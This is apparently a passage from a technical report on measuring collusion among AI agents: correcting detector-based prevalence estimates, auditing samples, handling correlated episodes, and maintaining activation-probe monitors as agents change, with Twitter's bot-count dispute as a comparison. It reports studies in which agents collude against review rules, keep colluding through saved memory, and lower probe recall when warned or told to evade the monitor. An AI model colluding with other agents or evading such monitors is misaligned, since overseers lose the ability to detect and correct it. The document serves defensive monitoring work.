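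When collusion is rare, the reviewer should get the episodes with the highest scores, not those near the median. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes a system in which a probe that needs little compute scores every case, and a model that needs more compute reviews the cases closest to the median score. This makes sense when about half the cases are positive, because the probe is then least sure about the cases near the median. But when one episode in 10,000 is collusive, the median episode is almost certainly honest.

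To check whether a reviewer is independent, an operator has to test the reviewer on the probe's false alarms rather than on ordinary honest episodes. By the 3/*n* rule, the reviewer must reject about 300 false alarms without confirming any to show that it confirms fewer than 1% of them. With its threshold set to flag 1% of honest episodes, the probe needs about 30,000 of them to produce 300 false alarms. A single detector would need as many episodes to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, but here the reviewer has to examine only 300.

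## Estimating how common collusion is

The share of episodes that a detector flags is not the prevalence of collusion. Like the bot counts, it includes false alarms and leaves out the collusion that the detector missed.

### Correcting the flagged share

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in medical screening. Let *p* be the share of episodes that the detector flags, with π, *R* and *F* again standing for the prevalence, the recall and the false positive rate. The flagged episodes are the collusive ones that the detector catches plus the honest ones it wrongly flags, so

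*p* = *R*π + *F*(1 − π).

Solving for π gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

π = (*p* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*).

Suppose a detector has a false positive rate of 1% and a recall of 0.86, the recall Mohsin and Rahman measured for their strongest probe. If it flags 1.2% of episodes, the estimated prevalence of collusion is (0.012 − 0.01) / (0.86 − 0.01), or 0.24%, a fifth of the flagged share. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate.

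| False positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.47% |
| 1% | 0.24% |
| 1.25% | −0.06% |

A negative prevalence is meaningless, and *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives one whenever the flagged share is below the false positive rate. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, which is reasonable if they also report an interval. Without one, "0%" looks like evidence that there was no collusion, when the data can't distinguish none from a little.

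An operator would need a very precise false positive rate to know which row of the table applies. Mohsin and Rahman's 1% rate comes from 19 false alarms in 1,900 honest episodes. Even if those episodes were independent, the true rate could be between 0.6% and 1.6%, so the prevalence in this example could be between zero and 0.7%.

Epidemiologists had this problem with a study of COVID-19 antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 1.5% of people tested positive. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) corrected that figure by several methods, and all but one of the intervals for prevalence included zero, because the false positive rate was estimated from only 371 samples. A larger set of 3,324 samples had 16 false positives, which puts the false positive rate between about 0.3% and 0.8%, below the 1.5% who tested positive.

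The correction is much more reliable when positive cases are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents. Its classifier flagged 26.1% of them, and the corrected estimate was 26.5%. The false positive rate was estimated from only eight errors on 137 harmless skills, so it could be from about 3% to 11%. Any rate in that range would still put the corrected prevalence between 21% and 29%.

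If one episode in 10,000 is collusive, collusion adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the share that Mohsin and Rahman's probe flags at its 1% threshold. An operator would need about 5 million honest episodes to measure the false positive rate that precisely. At the 0.1% threshold, nearly 800,000 would be enough, so a stricter threshold helps even though it misses more collusion. The correction is usable only when the flagged share is clearly above the highest plausible false positive rate. Both error rates must also be measured on episodes like those the operator wants to count.

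### When recall comes from staged cases

Mohsin and Rahman measured their recall of 86% on agents instructed to collude, and the probe mostly detected the instruction. Its recall could be much lower on agents that collude without being told to. If recall were 20%, the same flagged share of 1.2% would imply a prevalence of 1.1%, and if it were 5%, a prevalence of 5%. If recall were no higher than the false positive rate, the flagged share would contain no information about prevalence. This may be true of some kinds of collusion, since the probe did no better than guessing on the episodes from Shi and colleagues.

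An operator who knows the false positive rate but not the recall can still calculate a minimum prevalence by assuming that recall is 100%, the highest it can be. In this example, the minimum is (0.012 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01), or about 0.2%. The operator can't use staged cases to calculate a maximum.

In the most extreme case, a detector flags nothing, and the correction can only give zero or a negative number, whatever its recall. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automatic quality check on the conversations of an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check did not fail any of 100 conversations in which a human review confirmed 23 distinct defects.

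In a set of 220 conversations, the language model that judged them had noted a suspected bug in 125. But the developers had not connected its notes or scores to the check, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An operator who never receives an alarm from a collusion monitor should therefore test whether the monitor can deliver one.

Zhang and colleagues also warn against mixing units. They measured recall by recurring type of defect (the check caught two of nine), but the flagged share counts conversations. They therefore offer only as a rough illustration their estimate that such a check understates defects three- to sixfold. Similarly, recall measured per agent can't be used to correct a flagged share measured per episode.

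### Reviewing flagged and unflagged episodes

An operator can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by having people review a random sample of the episodes to be counted. The sample has to include episodes that the detector did not flag. In the invented example below, the detector has flagged 12,000 of a million episodes, and reviewers examine 600 flagged episodes and 600 unflagged ones.

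| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 12,000 | 988,000 |
| Reviewed | 600 | 600 |
| Found to be collusive | 100 | 0 |
| Episodes that each reviewed one represents | 20 | 1,647 |
| Estimated collusive episodes | 2,000 | 0 |
| Plausible range | 1,700 to 2,400 | 0 to 4,900 |

The reviewers found collusion in 100 of 1,200 episodes, or 8.3%, but this overstates the overall rate because they deliberately oversampled flagged episodes. Weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 2,000 collusive episodes, or 0.2% of the total. Adding the ranges for the two groups gives roughly 1,700 to 7,300 episodes, or 0.17% to 0.73%.

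Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the unflagged episodes, even though the reviewers found no collusion in the 600 they sampled. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean sample of that size can't exclude a rate of 0.5%, or about 4,900 of the 988,000 unflagged episodes. A single collusive episode in the sample would have added 1,647 to the estimate and nearly doubled it. The operator also learns little about recall, because the detector may have caught all the collusion or only 29% of it (2,000 of 6,900).

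More reviews should therefore go to unflagged episodes. Reviewing 100 flagged and 1,100 unflagged episodes, with similar results, would lower the top of the range from 7,300 to about 5,800. Making the range for unflagged episodes as narrow as the one for flagged episodes would take about 4,200 clean reviews.

The operator can get more from these reviews by dividing the unflagged episodes into bands by score and sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely. The estimate then has to weight each band by its share of the unflagged episodes. The sample still has to include low-scoring episodes, because a kind of collusion that is new to the detector may score no higher than honest work. If collusion is as rare as one episode in 10,000, even this approach will usually give only an upper limit on the rate. That may be enough for an operator who needs to know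 that fewer than one episode in 1,000 is collusive, which requires reviewing about 3,000 episodes and finding no collusion.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and the weights multiply the effect of those mistakes on the estimate. If reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of honest episodes collusive, they will make about three such mistakes in 600 unflagged episodes, which adds about 4,900 false cases to the estimate. A second person with fuller evidence should check every apparent case among the unflagged episodes. Reviewers also miss real problems. Zhang and colleagues had two people independently label 80 conversations. The two reviewers disagreed on eight, and in seven of those, one of them had missed a real defect.

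An operator can measure how often reviewers miss collusion by mixing known cases into the episodes they review, though these cases will probably be staged. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (2022) covers the statistics of combining a weighted sample with an imperfect test.

### Twitter's "fewer than 5%"

The best-known dispute about such an estimate took place in 2022. Elon Musk agreed in April to buy Twitter for $44 billion, then tried to withdraw in July, claiming among other things that Twitter had far more fake accounts than it admitted. Twitter had estimated in its annual report that false or spam accounts made up fewer than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users" (mDAU) in the fourth quarter of 2021. Twitter counted an account as an mDAU if it logged in on a given day through Twitter's website, a paid product or an app that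 can show advertisements. mDAU averaged 217 million that quarter.

Twitter estimated spam by having people review a random sample of accounts, not by using a classifier. In its reply to Musk's countersuit, Twitter (2022) said it drew 100 accounts at random every day, about 9,000 a quarter. In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Twitter (2022) said that several trained reviewers judged each account independently, and that an account counted as false or spam if it broke Twitter's rules on spam and manipulation. The reviewers used public posts and private data, including contact details and how the owner had registered the account.

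The precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so Musk's weakest argument was that 100 accounts a day was a tiny fraction of Twitter's users. If reviewers judge 5% of 9,000 accounts to be spam, the margin of error is about half a percentage point. But that margin covers only chance differences in which accounts are sampled. If the reviewers recognised only half of the spam accounts, a measured rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%, however large the sample. Twitter's filings give no error rate for its reviewers.

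Musk's own estimate relied on Botometer. His advisers ran it on accounts that publicly tweeted or liked something in the first week of July 2022, and found that a third might be false or spam. About 70% of Twitter's monetizable daily active users (mDAU) had no such public activity. Musk's lawyers assumed that all of those were genuine and applied the one-third figure only to the other 30%. They presented the result, 10%, as the minimum share of mDAU that were false or spam.

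The estimate from Musk's lawyers would be a minimum only if Botometer raised no false alarms, and in May it had given Musk's own account a bot score of 4 out of 5. The lawyers did not give the score above which they counted an account as a bot. Botometer looks for automation, while Twitter's rules allow many automated accounts, such as those that report earthquakes. The public data also included many accounts that Twitter did not count in its monetizable daily active users (mDAU).

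Nobody had measured Botometer's error rates on the accounts that Musk's advisers scored, and applying the correction to his figure shows that they must have differed from the rates that Ferrara reports for the TwiBot-20 benchmark. With the benchmark's rates, Botometer would flag between 22% and 30% of accounts whatever the true share of bots, but it flagged a third of the accounts that Musk's advisers scored.

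Other analyses for Musk also disagreed. Reuters' *Twitter lawyer tells court Musk has not backed up claims* (2022) reports that, according to Twitter's lawyer, two data scientists Musk employed had estimated 5.3% and 11% in early July. SecurityWeek reports that CounterAction, a firm that worked with Ferrara, put spam among monetizable accounts at 10% to 14.2%, depending on the measurement. One side in the dispute had therefore hired Ferrara, who defended the published bot counts.

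The two sides also counted suspended accounts differently. Musk's lawyers pointed out that in the first quarter of 2022 Twitter had suspended over 14 million accounts after counting them in mDAU earlier that quarter. Twitter replied that these accounts had added less than a million to its average. Both figures can be right, because an account that is active for six days of a 90-day quarter adds only a fifteenth of a user to the daily average, so 14 million of them add about 930,000. An operator that halts suspicious agents can likewise count either all the groups that ever colluded or the number colluding at a typical moment.

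Twitter's method was much better than Musk's for the question it addressed, but outsiders could not check most of the work. They did not have the private data, the sampled accounts or the reviewers' decisions, and Twitter's historical data left out accounts it had since suspended for spam. Twitter gave Musk some of this information, including its decisions on individual accounts for one period, but told the Commission that investors did not need more detail than its filings contained. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 without a trial, so the court never decided whether the 5% figure was right.

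### Episodes that share agents or memory

The margins of error so far assume that episodes are independent. This assumption fails when agents keep a memory, because a pair that colluded yesterday is likely to collude today. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono measured how strong this effect can be in pairs of agents that check each other's code under a rule they can't satisfy. He saved each pair's history once the agents had broken the rule together twice, then resumed it under different conditions. He used 15 histories for each of three models.

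When Cahyono told the agents that the reward for accepting each other's work had stopped, they still both accepted in 56%, 100% and 97% of later episodes, depending on the model. When he erased both agents' memories at the moment the reward stopped, they never both accepted. When he deleted only part of the memory, such as past messages or private reflections, they often continued. Cahyono selected pairs that had already colluded, so these percentages don't estimate how common collusion is. But they show that several episodes from one pair can amount to little more than one observation.

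The dependence can also spread to new pairs. Cahyono replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy while the reward continued. With one model, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were fresh. With a second model, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. With the third, it emerged in every run under both conditions. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the new agent used a different model. Two pairs that share a member are therefore not independent, even if their other members have never interacted.

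Suppose an operator reviews ten episodes from each of 200 pairs of agents and finds that four pairs colluded every time and the others never did. Collusion then occurred in 40 of 2,000 episodes, or 2%. Treating the episodes as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5% to 2.7%. But episodes from the same pair all had the same outcome, so the effective sample is 200 pairs, four of which colluded, and the interval is 0.6% to 5%.

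Most cases are less extreme. A sample of *n* episodes gives about as precise an estimate as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent episodes, where *m* is the number of episodes per pair and ρ is the correlation between two episodes from the same pair. With ten episodes per pair and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 2,000 episodes give about the same precision as 364 independent ones. Reviewing more pairs is therefore usually better than reviewing more episodes from each.

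A cluster bootstrap gives an interval without requiring an estimate of ρ. The operator groups episodes that share memory or agents into clusters. A program then draws clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as in the original sample. It keeps every episode in each cluster it draws, calculates the prevalence, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Cahyono did this with 4,000 repetitions, drawing whole histories.

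The same method can include uncertainty about the detector's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on the same scientific paper were similar. The classifier's recall and false positive rate had been estimated from small samples. In each of 10,000 repetitions, the researchers therefore drew new values for both rates, along with 82 papers drawn with replacement, and applied the Rogan-Gladen correction.

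A bootstrap fails when every cluster gives the same result. If none of 200 pairs colluded, every repetition gives zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The 3/*n* rule still works, but *n* must be the number of pairs, so the upper bound is 1.5%, rather than the 0.15% that 2,000 independent episodes would give. A bootstrap is also unreliable with only a few large clusters. For example, the agents on the July 2026 message board form a single cluster, so reporting one incident and its size is more informative than reporting a rate.

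### What to publish with an estimate

Two papers on using language models as judges recommend much of what a collusion estimate needs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that researchers state what they are estimating, whether they corrected the estimate, how they measured the judge's error rates, and which sources of random variation their intervals include. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds that the interval should reflect uncertainty from both the cases used to measure the judge's errors and the cases being counted. The table applies these ideas to collusion and compares them with what the two sides disclosed about Twitter.

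| | Twitter's estimate | Musk's estimate | An estimate of collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Accounts that break Twitter's spam rules | Accounts with a high Botometer score | The coding rule, and whether the unit is an agent, a pair or an episode |
| Population | mDAU | Publicly active accounts, then extended to mDAU | Which systems and tasks, and whether halted episodes count |
| Dates | Fourth quarter of 2021 | First week of July 2022 | First and last day |
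| Detector and threshold | None, since people reviewed the accounts | Botometer, threshold not given | Exact version and threshold |
| Error rates | Not given for the reviewers | Not given | Recall and false positive rate, with the number and source of the test cases |
| Audited cases | About 9,000 a quarter | None mentioned | Numbers reviewed and found collusive, flagged and unflagged separately |
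| Interval | None | None | A 95% interval that allows for clusters |

An operator can publish everything in the last column without releasing a transcript, but outsiders then have to trust the reviewers' labels and the choice of sample. The Twitter case suggests a way to check both. Judge Kathaleen McCormick (2022) called Musk's demands for data "absurdly broad" because they would have covered trillions of data points. She instead ordered Twitter to hand over the 9,000 accounts it had reviewed for the fourth quarter of 2021 and documents showing how it had selected them. Only lawyers and data scientists on an agreed list could see the accounts.

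An audit of agent logs could use the same limited access, but the auditor should draw the sample. In METR's investigation, OpenAI selected the transcripts. To prevent this, the operator could first give the auditor a list of all episode numbers with a cryptographic hash of each log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. The auditor would then pick episodes at random, check the logs against their hashes, have independent coders label them on the operator's premises, and publish only the counts. Hashes can't reveal episodes that the operator left off the list, so the auditor should also compare the list with billing or computing records.

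Companies already let outsiders examine confidential systems in other areas. Ernst & Young's *Report of Independent Accountants*, produced under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission, covers Twitter's information security programme for the two years to September 2021. Such a report establishes whether a company has the procedures it claims to have. For a prevalence estimate, the auditor would also have to relabel a sample, because reviewers can miss half the cases even when the company follows its procedure.

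The operator must also keep the logs long enough to correct past estimates. In 2022 Twitter discovered that it had been overcounting its users for three years, by less than 1% in the quarters it could check. It could not recalculate the figures from before the fourth quarter of 2020 because it no longer had the data.

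## Keeping a detector accurate as agents change

A prevalence estimate depends on the detector's measured error rates, so it goes out of date when they do. Drift is any change over time in the cases, the detector or the setting that makes earlier accuracy figures invalid. The population can change to include kinds of account or agent on which nobody has tested the detector. The behaviour the detector looks for can also change, as when spammers start to write their posts with a language model. Developers can release a new version of the detector, and a platform or model provider can stop supplying the data it needs.

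Cresci and colleagues use "model drift" more broadly, for any difference between a model's training data and the data it later scores, including differences that existed from the start. They warn that the accounts in a benchmark probably predate its publication by a few years. A bot detector trained on such a benchmark can therefore be out of date when it is released.

### How bot detectors went out of date

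In *LOBO* (short for "leave one botnet out"), Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) simulated the arrival of new kinds of bot. They trained a classifier on 500 accounts from each of the larger types of bot in their collection except one, plus an equal number of real users, then tested it on the withheld type. They did this 100 times for each type. The classifier was about 94% accurate when every type was in the training data, but it caught only 58% of the bots of a withheld type on average, and the figure ranged from less than 1% to 98%.

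They then added a few of the withheld bots back to the training data, in steps. The table shows what percentage of the remaining bots of that type the classifier caught.

| Type of bot | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty Bots, which lured people to blacklisted sites | 97.4 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 99.8 |
| Bots caught by honeypots | 80.0 | 79.9 | 80.7 | 84.3 |
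| Retweeters of an Italian politician | 0.8 | 72.0 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Spammers of job offers | 4.0 | 85.3 | 96.6 | 99.5 |
| Spammers of links to scam sites | 1.7 | 10.5 | 49.4 | 81.6 |

For some types, detection went from failing almost completely to succeeding almost completely after a few dozen examples. This is encouraging for people who maintain detectors, but someone must first find those examples without the detector's help.

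The result for the Bursty Bots is less impressive than it looks. One of the classifier's features measures how long an account kept tweeting after it was created, and Echeverría and colleagues chose it partly because the bots in this botnet tweeted immediately and then stopped. The botnet therefore influenced the classifier's design, even though they left it out of the training data. Botometer, which lacked that advantage, missed nearly all of the same bots.

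Language models changed the behaviour that bot detectors look for. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes 1,140 Twitter accounts that probably used ChatGPT to write their posts. The researchers found them because some had mistakenly posted the phrase "as an ai language model", which chatbots often include when they decline a request. A search for the phrase returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Many of those accounts may have belonged to people, but some kept linking to the same three suspicious websites, and the researchers then collected every account that did so. This search would have missed a botnet whose owner filtered out the phrase. For comparison, the researchers used datasets that others had built to train bot detectors. The tweets in those datasets were from years before ChatGPT existed, so a detector trained on them would have had no examples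 of posts written by ChatGPT.

Botometer's first version came out in 2014 and its fourth in 2020. Ferrara quotes its developers, who list routine upgrades among its advantages. An upgrade may well improve each new score, but it can also make new scores hard to compare with old ones, as the swing in the results for Congress suggests. Botometer kept an account's score but not the tweets behind it. Unless researchers had saved the tweets themselves, they could not run a new version on the old data to measure how much of a change in scores came from the upgrade.

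After Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, researchers could no longer measure Botometer's error rates on current accounts. The tool's published accuracy figures describe Twitter as it was before then.

An operator who switches a group of agents to a closed model can lose access to their activations. Switching from one open model to another can also break a probe, because the two models may represent text with different numbers of activations. Rose and colleagues tried a probe from Qwen3-32B on GPT-OSS-120b. Qwen's activation vectors contain 5,120 numbers and GPT-OSS's contain 2,880, so they had to cut the longer vectors to fit, and they treat the result as exploratory. Apart from this test, they trained a new probe for each model, as did Mohsin and Rahman.

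### When scores shift but their order holds

When Mohsin and Rahman moved their strongest probe between committee votes and code review without changing its threshold, its false alarm rate rose from the intended 1% to 2.5% and 4.0%. The probe still ranked collusive episodes above honest ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.994 on code review and 0.966 on committee votes.

Both can be true because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of honest episodes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so that 1% of them exceed a threshold 2.33 above the mean. If new work raises every episode's score by 0.4, the order doesn't change, but 2.7% of honest episodes now exceed the threshold. If it raises them by 0.6, 4.2% do. In the earlier example of a million episodes, a rise from 1% to 4% would add about 30,000 false alarms.

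Rewording the prompts alone also changed the scores. Honest agents given an extra instruction scored higher than expected when its wording was absent from the probe's training data. Mohsin and Rahman solved this by setting the threshold on episodes with a wording held out of training. The false positive rate was then 1.0% against a target of 1%, and 5.6% against a target of 5%.

The threshold failed much more badly in their experiment with fine-tuned agents. The probe flagged every group that contained copies trained to collude, but also 21% of the groups with copies trained on honest replies and 28% of those with the original model. Since the original model had the higher rate, fine-tuning can't be the main cause of these false alarms, and something else about the new set-up must have raised the scores. The probe trained on agents' free choices had no false alarms but a recall of only 14%.

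Recalibrating the threshold does not help if the detector no longer ranks collusive runs above honest ones, and enlarging the group can cause this. On NARCBench's six kinds of task other than blackjack, the method that uses the highest score in the group had an AUROC of 0.84 with four agents. When Rose and colleagues used eight agents, still with two colluders, the AUROC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing. The other four methods also got worse on these tasks, but all five stayed close to 1.00 on blackjack.

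### Agents that know about the detector

Mohsin and Rahman also told every agent that a monitor was reading its messages and its internal state. Recall fell from 0.87 to 0.71 with the probe and threshold unchanged. When they also told the colluders to try to get past the monitor, recall fell to 0.55.

False alarms almost disappeared at the same time, because the warning lowered all scores. An operator who counted only false alarms would conclude that the detector had improved. Most of the lost recall came from this overall drop, so resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

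Two other experiments also found that the ranking stays mostly intact after a warning. Rose and colleagues told agents that they were being evaluated, and the agents colluded anyway. The average AUROC of the highest-score method fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, and the largest drop for any of the five methods was about 0.07. Rose and colleagues also cite a study by Das and colleagues, who warned colluders about a probe. The probe's AUROC hardly changed, but it caught far fewer colluders at a fixed threshold.

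All of these agents learned of the monitor from a prompt, and those that tried to evade it did so because the prompt told them to. Agents that had practised against the probe in training might evade it better, but Mohsin and Rahman leave testing this to later work. Agents may also become suspicious without being told anything. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models more often suspect they are being tested. If that suspicion changes a model's activations, a threshold set on staged episodes may be wrong for ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

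### From instructed to emergent collusion

An operator who trained a detector on instructed collusion may need it to catch collusion that nobody ordered. Most of the evidence on this comes from Shi and colleagues' environment, in which two agents accept each other's work against the rules. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance there, while Rose and colleagues report partial transfer in their own runs.

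Rose and colleagues also built a second test that imitates part of the July 2026 incident. Agents could find a request for help on a shared message board and post a solution there, though nobody told them to. The table gives the AUROC of each of their methods, all trained on cases where agents were told to collude in a committee.

| Method | What it uses | Accepting each other's work | Message board |
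|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted Concatenation | All agents' activations, ordered by score | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Activation Alignment | Similarity between agents' activations | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Deception Split | Gap between high and low scorers | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Asymmetry Probe | Spread and average of the scores | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Peak Suspicion | Highest score | 0.49 | 0.55 |

We can learn very little from the message-board column because only four agents posted a solution in 1,152 runs with four agents each. With four positive cases, a detector that guessed at random would reach 0.74 about one time in 20, and 0.74 was the best of five results.

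In the environment where agents accept each other's work, the two teams disagree less than their summaries suggest. Both found that a single probe score did no better than chance. The two methods that did better use whole sets of activations, which Mohsin and Rahman's probe does not. Scores may fail here because the probes were trained on agents with a secret instruction, and these agents have none. Comparing scores within a group also helps little when the group has only two members and both are colluding.

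Even the 0.73 may not reflect collusion. Rose and colleagues recorded these activations while the agents reflected on the round, when the verdicts may already have been in the context. The label depends on those verdicts, so the method could have detected that an agent had accepted the work. The two teams also used different episodes and models, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

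The word-counting classifier beat the probe on Shi and colleagues' episodes because the agents discussed the arrangement openly in their chat. An operator who replaced a text monitor with a probe would have lost the better detector for this kind of collusion, so running both is safer. Neither result gives a recall figure for emergent collusion in general.

### An upkeep procedure

The steps below assume that the detector has already passed the tests for by-products and has a threshold.

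1. **Freeze every version.** Record the exact detector, its scaling and threshold, the agents' model, their prompts, and any language model that acts as a judge. Keep the episodes themselves, so that a later version can score them again.
2. **Keep a fixed reference set.** It should contain colluders, decliners, honest coordinators and ordinary honest groups, and nobody should train or tune the detector on it. Score the stored data again on a regular schedule. The episodes can't have changed, so if their scores have, something in the detector or its software did.
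3. **Recalibrate on recent honest episodes.** The reference set grows old, so it can't show what honest work looks like now. Reset the threshold on current episodes from the same kind of work.
4. **Plant known cases.** Run staged collusion through the live system, where it can do no real harm, without telling the people who review alarms. Vary the wording and the kind of collusion, and leave these cases out of calibration and prevalence estimates.
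5. **Retest at each change of model or prompt.** A new tool, a private channel or a larger group also counts as a change. Run the tests before the new set-up goes live, and train a new probe if the model is different.
6. **Set a date on which the figures lapse.** After that date, or after any change in step 5 if it comes sooner, treat the old recall and false positive rate as history and measure them again.

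When a new version of the detector replaces an old one, the operator should run both for a while. Suppose the old version flagged 1.0% of episodes last month and the new one flags 1.8% this month. If the old version flags 1.1% of this month's episodes, then 0.1 percentage points of the rise came from changes in the episodes and 0.7 from the upgrade. Nobody could make this comparison for the counts of German bots.

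For step 3, Mohsin and Rahman sort the scores of *m* honest episodes from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (1 − α)(*m* + 1), rounded up, where α is the target false positive rate. With 999 episodes and a target of 1%, that is position 990. A new honest episode's score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,000 gaps between and around the 999 scores. Ten of those gaps lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10 in 1,000. This holds only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, which is why the calibration episodes must be recent. The 1% is an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 episodes, the threshold from any one sample could have a true false positive rate from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

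Step 4 requires enough planted cases to reveal a real decline. If recall is still 87%, a detector will catch seven or fewer of ten cases about one time in eight, so catching only seven is weak evidence of a decline. With 100 cases, it will almost never catch 71 or fewer. Planted cases measure recall only on staged collusion, but they also show whether an alarm reaches anyone.

No study of collusion detectors has measured how quickly their accuracy decays, so the lapse date in step 6 is a judgement. Three months would be a cautious start for agents whose prompts change often, and the operator could extend it if several checks in a row find no change. Outdated accuracy figures can seriously distort a prevalence estimate. If recall fell from 0.87 to 0.55, as it did with the agents told to evade the monitor, and the operator still corrected with 0.87, then with no false alarms the estimate would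 be about 63% of the true prevalence (0.55 / 0.87).

Taken together, the checks help to identify what has changed.

| Reference set | Planted cases | Alarms in ordinary use | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores change | Any result | Any result | A change in the detector or its software |
| Steady | Recall falls | Fewer | Lower scores for all agents, perhaps because they know of the detector |
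| Steady | Recall holds | More | A change in honest work, or more collusion; only a review of the alarms can tell which |
| Steady | None caught | None | Lost access to data, or alarms that reach nobody |

### When the "honest" episodes include collusion

Recalibration is the weak point of the procedure because it requires honest episodes, and an operator who could reliably pick those out would not need a detector. Suppose the operator takes 10,000 recent episodes, assumes that all are honest, and sets the threshold so that the top 100 exceed it. If 60 of those 100 are really collusive, only the other 40 are false positives, and the true false positive rate is 0.4% instead of the intended 1%. The threshold is therefore too high, and the detector misses collusion it could have caught.

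This matters more when collusion is common relative to the target false positive rate. If one episode in 10,000 is collusive, a sample of 10,000 contains about one, which hardly affects a threshold set for a 1% rate. With a 0.1% target, only ten episodes in the sample score above the threshold, and if five of them were collusive, the true false positive rate would be half the target.

Regular recalibration can also hide an increase in collusion. If the operator resets the threshold every month to flag 1% of that month's episodes, the flagged share will stay the same whether or not collusion is spreading. Once high-scoring collusion makes up more than 1% of episodes, some of it will go unflagged. The operator should apply last month's threshold to this month's episodes before setting a new one, and investigate if the flagged share has risen above 1%.

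Reviewers don't have to check the whole calibration sample, because only episodes near or above the threshold have much effect on it. In the example, they could examine the top 200, using evidence that the detector doesn't have. If they confirm that 60 are collusive and remove them, 9,940 remain, and the top 1% of those is 99 episodes. If all 60 were among the top 100, the new threshold would be at about 159th place on the original list, within the 200 they reviewed. They should remove only confirmed collusion, because discarding honest episodes that merely looked suspicious would lower the threshold too far and increase false alarms.

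Collusive episodes with low scores barely move the threshold, but the detector also misses them. Only the random review of unflagged episodes can find them, and the operator already needs that review to estimate prevalence.

As a further check, the operator can rerun some of the same tasks with no private channel between the agents, which makes collusion harder, and set a second threshold on those episodes. If the live threshold is well above the second one, the live sample might contain collusion. The gap might also reflect only the difference in set-up, as the false alarms on Mohsin and Rahman's unmodified model show, so the operator should first review the live episodes that score between the two thresholds.
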